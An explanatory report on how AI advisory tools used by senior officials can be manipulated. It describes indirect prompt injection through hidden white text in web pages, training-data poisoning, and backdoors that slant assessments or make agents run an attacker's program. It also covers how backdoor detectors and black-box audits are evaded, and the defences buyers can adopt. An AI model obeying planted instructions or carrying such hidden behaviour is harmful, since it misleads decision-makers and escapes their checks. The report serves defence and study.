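# Securing the AI advisory tools senior officials rely on against adversarial manipulation

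## What AI advisory tools are and where they can be manipulated

An AI advisory tool uses a language model to find, summarise, analyse or draft material for an official's decision. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Ministries, armed forces and intelligence services adopted these tools on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. Some built or bought their own. Many officials also use the consumer chatbots ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (Elon Musk's company xAI).

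Senior officials have always based their decisions on what other people see and conclude for them. In *AI and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both their senses and their sense-making to a service that can do what they cannot do first-hand. An advisory tool takes on part of both jobs by selecting the documents that will count as evidence and producing a first interpretation of them.

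Senior officials' reliance on AI advisory tools makes the tools worth attacking. In adversarial manipulation, someone other than the user deliberately changes the tool's output to the user to serve their own ends. The attacker needs only some influence over what goes into the tool or how it works, and doesn't have to meet the official or have an agent in the private office.

### From question to briefing

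In a hypothetical example, every morning at seven a foreign minister receives a two-page briefing on a stretch of river border that the country disputes with a neighbour. A desk officer prepares it with an advisory tool. This morning, one item concerns a crossing where the neighbour's army has pitched tents and parked bridging equipment. The two governments begin talks on Thursday, and the minister needs to know whether the soldiers are on an exercise that will end within the week or are settling in.

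Before the desk officer types anything, the supplier and the ministry's technical staff have given the tool standing instructions to use neutral language, keep each item to two paragraphs, name a source for every claim and give a level of confidence. The desk officer then asks what has changed at the crossing since yesterday and what the change most likely means.

In the next step, retrieval, the tool searches a collection of documents and selects the best matches. The ministry's collection holds embassy cables, the defence attaché's reports, news agency copy and a feed of pages from the open web. In a common design, software cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A passage that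 closely matches the subject may still be unreliable. For example, a blog post that names the crossing may match the question better than an attaché's cable that uses the old name of the village. For this item the search returns eight passages: one cable, two agency stories, a statement from the neighbour's defence ministry, a commercial satellite company's note and three articles from regional news sites.

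The tool puts those passages into the context, which is all the text a model has when it writes an answer: instructions, the user's question and retrieved documents. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Labels can mark where a document starts and stops, but commands arrive through the same channel as the material they apply to.

From these eight passages of uneven quality, the model drafts an assessment that the deployment is probably a seasonal engineering exercise, with medium confidence and two paragraphs of support. The desk officer checks two of the sources, cuts the support to one sentence and drops the confidence level because the page is full. The head of department reads the result at half past six and changes a word. The minister reads a single line saying that the exercise at the crossing should end this week, and lets the talks go ahead as planned. Neither the head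 of department nor the minister has seen the original passages.

Real government tools are built in a similar way. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an inquiry by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Germany and Switzerland, describes several. Redbox, a British tool for research and for summarising documents, could format its answer as a Cabinet note. The consultancy Accenture helped build it as a "wrapper" around models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download.

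### Five points of entry

Suppose the soldiers at the crossing are settling in, but somebody wants the minister to believe they are there for an exercise. That person could act at five places on the path.

An attacker can tamper with the model before the ministry receives it. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor might give sound answers on every subject until someone mentions a particular river crossing. A foreign intelligence service could attempt this by publishing text where developers are likely to collect it. The developer itself, or an insider there, could do it more directly. If a ministry runs a downloadable model, anyone who has altered or repackaged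 the files is also a possible attacker. A lobbyist would usually have easier ways to manipulate the tool.

The supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes to the tool before it reaches the user: training data, model, software, hosting and updates. At least three companies contributed to Redbox, besides the government's own team. Someone who can edit a tool's standing instructions can manipulate it without knowing how to train models. Adding one line saying that official statements from the neighbouring country deserve special weight would bias every item about the border. A supplier with interests of its own, such as a large contract in the neighbouring country, already has the access to do this. An insider at the supplier or in the ministry may have it too, and a foreign intelligence service could get it by breaking in or by pressuring a company within its reach. A domestic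 faction may not need to break in if one of its appointees runs the ministry's digital service.

**Documents that carry instructions.** In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in a document, email or web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction. One of the three regional news articles might contain white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to describe the deployment as routine. A desk officer who opens the page would see an ordinary article. Anyone who can get text into the collection can do this, including a foreign service with a website, a lobbyist who emails a position paper, or a member of the public who fills in an online form.

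A **planted source** is a document with false or slanted content, but no hidden instruction, put where the tool will retrieve it. The three regional articles might all come from one office in the neighbour's capital, each citing a different villager who has heard that the troops leave on Friday. The tool works as designed when it finds that the articles agree and reflects their agreement in the draft. This method suits lobbyists and domestic factions because it resembles ordinary public relations and often breaks no law. Foreign services have long used it under older names, and an insider can file a slanted memo in the ministry's own archive. The desk officer lacks provenance, a record of where a model, document or claim came from and who has changed it. Good provenance would trace the three articles to their common origin.

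The last target is **readers' trust** in the tool's drafts. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, by following its wrong advice or missing what it fails to report. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an automated system's advice even when it is right. An attacker who can corrupt one item a year benefits from automation bias, because each accurate briefing in between gives the minister's staff another reason to stop checking. A faction that wants a correct warning ignored can encourage aversion by leaking a few of the tool's sillier mistakes to the press the week before. Neither tactic changes the tool's output, but both can affect whether a false item does harm or a true one does good. Anyone with influence in the minister's office can try to shift this trust, including the supplier's sales staff, who have a commercial reason to encourage reliance.

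These adversaries want different errors. The neighbour's intelligence service wants the minister to stay calm while the neighbour's engineers dig in. A lobbyist for a haulage firm, who wants the crossing open to lorries, would also welcome a reassuring briefing. A domestic faction that opposes the talks wants to cause alarm, and would welcome a briefing that presented a real military exercise as an invasion. A defender who looks only for slant in the neighbour's favour will therefore miss part of the threat. An insider with a grievance may act alone, and one with debts may act for any of the other adversaries.

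### Error, slant and theft

Most wrong briefings will not involve an adversary. Models make factual mistakes, and staff pass them on. A letter to President Trump from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cites press reports that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. Models can also err in ways that a fact-check would not catch. AlgorithmWatch ran small trials using the kind of prompt an official might write. In one, a model rated the strength of the same argument for nuclear power under two different named sources. The rating was 0.78 out of 1 when the argument was attributed to a Swiss university's economic institute. It fell to 0.58 when the argument was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, on the ground that such a body was unlikely to hold that view. Many people would instead give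 extra credit to an argument strong enough to persuade an opponent.

In another trial, the model replied to emails from two German political offices asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. It told the office of a centre-left politician that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right, that it favoured caution. It expressed medium confidence both times. But the two emails set out opposite worries, so the politicians' names may not account for the reversal. AlgorithmWatch presents the trials as exploratory and reports that similar changes did not have a similar effect in some other cases. Still, an adversary can exploit a skew that arises by accident. If a model gives more weight to a text with a respectable name on it, for example, an adversary can put such a name on a planted article.

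A supplier's slant becomes manipulation when the supplier conceals it. Musk has openly said he wants Grok to avoid "politically correct" answers, so a ministry that buys Grok can allow for that as it allows for the politics of a newspaper. The House Democrats cite such changes in their letter as proof that the people who design a chatbot can bend it to their own business interests, politics or private aims. The letter is partisan but right on this narrow point, because a supplier that can announce one adjustment can make another without announcing it. Disclosing a slant also does not guarantee how large its effect will be. According to the letter, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025 after changes of this kind, an effect nobody had announced.

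Intruders could manipulate an advisory tool by planting material in the systems it draws on, a danger that government security offices know less well than data theft. On 24 November 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, reported a breach at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. One unnamed source confirmed the breach, and another said it had not touched classified systems. According to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), analysts used the system to examine open-source (publicly available) intelligence, and it remains unknown who the attackers were or what, if anything, they stole. Neither account describes any manipulation. But an advisory tool would look for its documents in a system of this kind, so investigators would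 have to establish whether the intruders left anything in it, as well as what they took.

Manipulated advice can be harder to detect than a leak. A leak may come to light when a newspaper prints the stolen documents or a neighbour's negotiators arrive already knowing the minister's fallback position. A minister who receives a manipulated briefing has no unaltered version to compare it with. If the briefing says a troop deployment is "probably an exercise" and the troops stay, the ministry is more likely to review its forecasting than to search for an intruder, because an honest analyst could have made the same mistake. Agreement among colleagues is a weaker check than it appears, because departments that put similar questions to the same tool will tend to get similar answers. AlgorithmWatch warns that such convergence can pass for consensus.

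Even when a policy is public, it is hard to establish whether an AI tool influenced it. After the Trump administration published its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the numbers. The formula matched the answer several chatbots gave when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source.

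An attacker outside the ministry cannot easily tell whether a planted article reached the model's context, or whether the desk officer cut the sentence that came from it. The attacker also risks discovery, because the article stays in the collection, where someone with a log of past searches can find it, but only if they have a reason to look.

Ordinary use seldom exposes manipulation, so much of the evidence about a tool's security has to come from people who attack it on purpose. These testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A low rate means little unless they tried adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence and revise until one works or the budget runs out. More broadly, a ministry should want assurance from its supplier, meaning evidence that others can inspect and that shows the tool meets stated security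 requirements in actual use.

### Who uses these tools

Officials get AI advice from tools their department has approved or from consumer chatbots on their private phones. The department has a contract with the supplier of an approved tool, so it can test the software before release, decide which collections the tool searches and keep a log. With a consumer chatbot, the supplier decides the standing instructions, which web pages the search covers and when the model changes, and the department may never learn that the conversation took place. The same models are used in both, so approval doesn't remove the risk of a backdoor or a planted source, but it does let the department add its own defences.

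The largest approved system with public figures is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal to commercial models. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it since its launch the previous December, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. He said about 80,000 used such tools before the second Trump administration. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the department will extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to a top Pentagon official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the system, so the two officials must have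 been counting different things, or one of them was wrong.

Both numbers show how common the tools have become but give little indication of how many senior decisions rest on them. Much of the use is clerical, but *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the portal for documents that legislators rely on. GenAI.mil began with Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. ChatGPT was approved only for unclassified work, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

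Intelligence agencies disclose less. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. On the civilian side, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) found that the US Treasury and the health department are among the agencies that use Grok to some degree. More than thirty civic groups have urged the White House budget office to suspend Grok, citing false and racist output.

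European governments have approved tools of their own, and the German states of Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg each have an assistant. Governments also replace these tools quickly. In the summer of 2025, Britain's Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October the British government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office is moving to Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice has arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants. This turnover matters for security because a department that carefully examined Redbox in June would have learned very little about the tools its staff were using by Christmas.

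Ministers' own use of AI is harder to see, so AlgorithmWatch looked for evidence in public statements and official replies. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he uses chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts, often for one or two hours a day. He enters loose ideas, asks the chatbot to order them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he had so far used no AI chatbots in his role as minister. The two statements are consistent only if all the use he described counts as private. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the Chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published.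 Merz, by then chancellor, had already said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on a pensions bill and found its suggestions astonishing, down to the wording.

Britain has released a little more. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. All were fairly simple. He asked, for example, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he might appear on. The government refused later, broader requests as "vexatious". In November 2026 the *Mail on Sunday* published photographs that appeared to show an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, consulting ChatGPT on a train before a speech in Cardiff. Downing Street confirmed that an aide had asked for comments on a finished draft and said the speech used none of the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing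 Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).

In each of these European cases, the politician, the office or a released document confirms that somebody used a chatbot. The evidence for the best-known American case is weaker. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), published in TIME magazine on 1 October 2026, reported that Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025 for an undisclosed meeting, and that Trump spent hours there asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to one unnamed official who was present, whose account *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes from the article, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. US forces seized Maduro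 the following month, and celebrations broke out. Unnamed officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

If that account is accurate, the president questioned the chatbot directly, in a meeting with the owner of the company that supplies it, eight months before the Pentagon added Grok to its list of approved tools. Asking the chatbot directly bypasses the desk officer and the head of department. One good forecast also seems to have greatly increased the president's trust in the chatbot.

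The account does not establish that the answer changed anything. No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation, according to the AFP report *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026), and Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time. House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia begin their letter by asking the president whether the story is true, and their examples of designers manipulating Grok come from other episodes. The White House did not immediately answer AFP, though an unnamed official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires. Raskin and Garcia want the prompts and answers preserved; without them, nobody who was not present can check what Trump asked or how Grok replied.

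## Checking the model for hidden behaviour

A log of prompts and answers shows how a model replied, but seldom whether somebody trained it to reply that way. Suppose the foreign ministry's model softens its assessment whenever a document names Varden, an invented engineering firm. Given a file on any other supplier with late deliveries and a failed inspection, the model warns of a serious risk. If the same file names Varden, the model mentions early difficulties that the firm is working to fix. On other subjects it behaves normally. If Varden also makes the bridging equipment parked at the river crossing, the minister's briefing will be slanted too.

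This model has a backdoor triggered by the company's name. *TrojAI*, a programme page from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives a military example. A model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing could have a backdoor that makes it class anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. To avoid raising users' suspicion, the trigger should be rare in normal use, or present only when the attacker wants the model to fail.

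### How a backdoor gets in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of chosen examples how to follow instructions and what to refuse. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes. An attacker can poison the data for either stage or change the weights directly.

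To poison pretraining data, an attacker has to put text where developers will collect it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's programme, describes a cheap way to do this. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, and the owners let some of those domains expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can change its content, while developers keep downloading from an address they already trust.

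Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach, but outside contractors often supply it, and an attacker could infiltrate one. Reese and colleagues cite research in which harmful behaviour could result from poisoning just 0.5% of the examples that teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

Someone who holds the model file can plant a hidden behaviour by editing the model's weights directly, without poisoning its training data. Researchers did this with a method called BadEdit, using 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned version of each to work out which weights to alter. They tried it on two older models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. In many tests, the trigger worked nearly every time, and performance on other inputs hardly changed. Later work used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger, so no particular word had to appear. An insider could make such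 an edit, and so could a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a public model under a similar name.

Most publicly known cases of model poisoning are demonstrations by researchers. Reese and colleagues report that experiments with their programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors miss many poisoned models.

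Ordinary accuracy tests miss even more. A buyer usually gives the model a set of questions with known answers and counts the correct ones. If two questions in a set of 5,000 mention Varden and the model gets both wrong, its score falls by 0.04 percentage points. The score may not fall at all, because a gently worded assessment can still get every fact right. A tester who asked about Varden specifically might notice the slant, but would first have to think of Varden among all the companies, people, places and phrases that could be triggers.

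### How much poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That assumption made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. In the largest experiment of its kind to that date, the team, which included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models read far more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned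 documents at random through each model's training data.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

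The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The effect was about the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Whether poisoning takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the training data determines how much work an attacker must do. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take roughly 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, whereas one person could produce the 250 that were enough. Collecting more text gives the attacker more places to plant documents without increasing the number needed. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with a trigger that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also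 held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

A model may need more than 250 documents to learn to favour Varden, because a consistent tilt in judgement is a less crude behaviour than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number grows with the complexity of the behaviour. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor.

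Other experiments come closer to changing a model's opinions. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. The Varden backdoor is similar, but its slant is positive. Reese and colleagues describe a study that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with several different aims, and manipulation of the model's beliefs was among the effects that survived later training. So an attacker can plant a slanted view, but nobody has established how few documents it would take in a large commercial model.

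In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues partly answered the question of whether a backdoor survives later clean training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but a ministry's tool answers far more than 32 questions.

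Those figures come from a trigger that looks ordinary, a file path containing a particular company's name. A string of rare symbols worked much less well, at 10.5% for the largest model. With an ordinary trigger, the attacker doesn't need to insert anything later, because users type the trigger themselves. If the trigger were "Varden", for example, a desk officer would set it off by asking about Varden. The more effective poisoned text was also ordinary prose, which stated a false rule as if it were documentation, so a filter has little to detect.

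Some of Hu and colleagues' attacks still succeeded when they cut the poison to 0.0005% of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The study concerns commands rather than advice, and its models are small. But it means that even a careful developer can't assume their own clean fine-tuning will undo the effects of poisoned web data.

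### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

IARPA's programme, which began in 2020, took the position of a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot inspect the data used to train it. The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for a series of competitions. Research teams submitted detectors, which ran on models the teams had never seen. The main score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

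The first of the programme's two methods, weight analysis, looks for traces of tampering in the weights without running the model. The investigator starts with a collection of similar models, each labelled as clean or deliberately poisoned. Software summarises every layer of every model in a few figures, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and how widely the weights vary. Some versions first subtract the weights of a clean reference model, so that only the changes remain. A classifier learns which patterns go with poisoning and estimates the probability that the suspect model is poisoned. This requires the full weights and the labelled collection, but not the training data or any idea of the trigger. It is usually fast, and in one malware-detection round a detector checked all the models in about ten minutes. But it produces only a probability, so a buyer has no trigger to show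 the supplier.

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its output to look for a trigger. The investigator takes some ordinary inputs, picks an output that an attacker might want, and adds the same small patch or few words to each input. The software calculates which change to the insertion would move the model furthest towards that output, makes that change, and repeats. If one small insertion forces the same output from many different inputs, the investigator has probably found a trigger or something that works like one.

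Inversion takes an extra step for text, because a word cannot be changed gradually. A team led from Purdue University solved this by treating the unknown word as a set of probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Their software adjusted the probabilities, then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to the most probable words. The standard form of inversion needs the weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing. Existing scanners took about 50 hours on average to check a single object-detection model before the Purdue team narrowed the search.

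Reese and colleagues give results for both methods. The best score for each in six of the rounds was:

| Competition round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text, September 2021 | none listed | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
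| Answering questions about a text, August 2023 | 0.97 | none listed |
| Large language models, April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

In the two object-detection rounds, weight analysis became less reliable when the models varied more. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what a clean model of that kind looked like. The February 2023 round mixed designs and datasets, and the best weight-analysis score fell to 0.75. A second weight-analysis method fell from 0.96 to 0.52, about what guessing would achieve. Weight analysis was also less accurate on larger models, because a small change can be spread across more weights. An advisory tool runs on a very large model, and a ministry will not have dozens of poisoned copies of it to train a classifier on.

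The perfect score for language models deserves the least weight of any result in the table, even though it looks the most relevant. The test set held 12 models, and the evaluators say the triggers turned out to be very easy to detect. Each poisoned model had learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed reply so thoroughly that it revealed both. One, for example, always followed the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer".

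The Purdue team's detector for that round, BAIT, searched for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. It added each token in the vocabulary to the end of ordinary prompts, as the possible start of a planted sentence, and followed the model's most probable continuation. If the model assigned nearly all the probability to each next word, whatever the prompt, the sentence was probably planted. Across 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

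A later round was closer to the Varden case. Its poisoned models answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, in different words each time. The Purdue team says it won both language-model rounds, but the table of trigger-inversion results has no score for this round. Like those advertisements, a softened assessment has no fixed sentence for BAIT to follow, so BAIT's high average is weak evidence that it would find the slant towards Varden.

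Detectors published since then share this weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model it scanned had 14 billion parameters. *LoRAScan* (2026) compared tools that watch a model in use and reject suspicious inputs. One tool, ConfGuard, did well on backdoors that make a model refuse to answer, since refusals tend to use the same few phrases, but poorly on backdoors that make a model write negatively about something. *LoRAScan*'s own detector did much better, rejecting 98.5% of triggered inputs and passing 96.6% of clean ones. But it works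 on adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model, and would not examine a slant already in the underlying model.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can also design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of the trigger phrase from the weights of two small models, without running them. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors. It succeeded on none of the 16 where the attacker froze a block of the model's layers while planting the backdoor, then filled that block with random noise or other changes to mislead the scan.

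### Natural trojans and the problem of removal

Some triggers arise by accident, when a model learns a wrong shortcut from data that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows in fields may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. A language model in AlgorithmWatch's trial showed a similar accidental weakness when it gave an argument a lower mark under an environmental group's name.

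Natural trojans make a detector's alarm hard to interpret. Many false positives in the programme came from models that were bad at something. The Purdue team reduced these false positives by comparing each suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between the two categories the model confused. If a pattern that makes a model mistake cats for dogs consists of the usual differences between cats and dogs, it is probably natural.

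Deliberate but harmless changes may also raise false alarms. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, one successful line of weight analysis was never tested on clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A ministry might fine-tune its model to use the official name of the disputed village whenever the old one comes up, and that rule could look much like a trigger in the weights. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove an attack. The minister is misled either way, but a ministry that wants to accuse its supplier needs to know whether there was an attack.

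Once a buyer has found a backdoor, the obvious next step is to remove it and keep the model. The programme scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's general ability kept)

Suppose a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 80% to 20%, removing three-quarters of it, and lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test from 60 to 54, keeping nine-tenths. The repair's fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The best fidelity shown for language models was about 0.52, while one team got above 0.9 on image classifiers.

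Even a perfect score would not certify a model as clean. The evaluators could measure the attack's success only because they had planted the trigger themselves. A buyer who has found one trigger doesn't know whether there are others, and some of the programme's image models contained four. Retraining can also mislead. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour disappeared from the tests but remained in the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a newer technique that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but says it also offers no general guarantee. A certificate would have to cover every input the model could receive. The mathematical defences that come closest add noise during training, so someone buying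 a finished model can't apply them.

These difficulties are why Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security challenge, despite the perfect scores in their own table. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an investigator can try each label as the attacker's target. A language model can accept and produce any text, so there is no such list to work through. Its trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation, and need not involve the same words each time. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection obsolete and the computation infeasible. That seems about right for a backdoor that subtly slants an assessment, but it may be a little too sweeping for planted sentences, on which BAIT and the Microsoft scanner do well.

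### Open weights and hosted models

Nearly all of these checks need the model's weights. A ministry has them if it runs an open-weight (downloadable) model, such as Llama. It can then scan the weights, compare a fine-tuned version with the original and repeat a test next year on exactly the same model. With a hosted model such as Gemini or ChatGPT, the supplier keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers and the ministry receives only answers.

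Hosted models can be partly inspected. BAIT needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, and the Purdue team tried it on three of OpenAI's closed models after planting backdoors in them through the company's fine-tuning service. But the supplier decides whether customers can see those probabilities, and a buyer who cannot see them can only ask questions and read the replies, which provide weak evidence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular person and found that they mostly passed audits from the outside, although a check of the training data found the planted examples.

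With present tools, the ability to scan a model for hidden behaviour is only a moderate argument for open weights. Developers who publish a model's weights seldom publish its training data, so an open model can be poisoned through web data as easily as a hosted one. Scanners have mostly been shown to work on models far smaller than a ministry would want for its briefings. Anyone can also alter and republish open weights, whereas a hosted model comes from one company that risks losing its contract.

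An open model's lasting advantage is that it stays the same until the ministry replaces it, so the ministry can examine it later with better detectors and reproduce a suspicious answer. A ministry that chooses a hosted model for its quality can get part of this advantage through a contract that requires the supplier to run agreed scans on the weights or let a cleared evaluator do so on the supplier's premises. The ministry would then depend on the supplier to present the same model that answers its questions, and to say when that model changes.

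### What a buyer can do

Since no scan can prove that a large language model is free of hidden behaviour, a buyer has to reduce the opportunities for tampering and limit the damage a hidden slant could do. Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where the data and the model came from, a dedicated team that attacks the model before deployment, and monitoring afterwards.

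The ministry should ask for provenance records first, because they are easy to request before signing a contract and hard to reconstruct later. The records should show which base model and version the ministry is getting, who fine-tuned it and who could edit the fine-tuning data, and they should name any contractors the supplier used. Nobody can vouch for every page in a pretraining collection of hundreds of billions of words, but fine-tuning sets are small enough to sample and read, and an example that praises Varden for no reason would stand out. If a supplier cannot produce even these records, the ministry has a reason to consider another supplier.

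Signed weights protect the model file on its way to the ministry. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. The developer then signs that string with a private cryptographic key. The ministry recalculates the string from the file it received and uses the developer's public key to check the signature against it. If they match, nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. This check catches a doctored copy that a stranger uploads under a similar name. It does not catch poisoning that happened before signing, because a developer can sign a model that favours Varden without knowing it. A customer of a hosted model has no file to check, so it needs the supplier to verify signatures internally and show the records.

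Comparing the tool with an independent model requires no access to the weights, so it works for hosted tools too. The desk officer's technical colleagues could give the same eight passages about the crossing to a model from another developer and see whether the two assessments differ. A more targeted test is to replace "Varden" with an invented company throughout a set of documents and ask the same question many times with each version. If the assessment hardens without the name "Varden", somebody should find out why. The reason may be innocent, since a model may have learned facts about a real company that the documents leave out. The test also depends on choosing the right names, but a foreign ministry can make a good start by listing the governments, companies and politicians that stand to gain from its decisions.

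The second model has to be independent of the first. Two tools with different brand names may both run on versions of the same base model and share any backdoor in it. Even separately built models learn from many of the same web pages, so poisoned data in a popular source could affect both. Agreement between separately built models is useful evidence against tampering by one supplier, but much weaker evidence against tampering with the public web.

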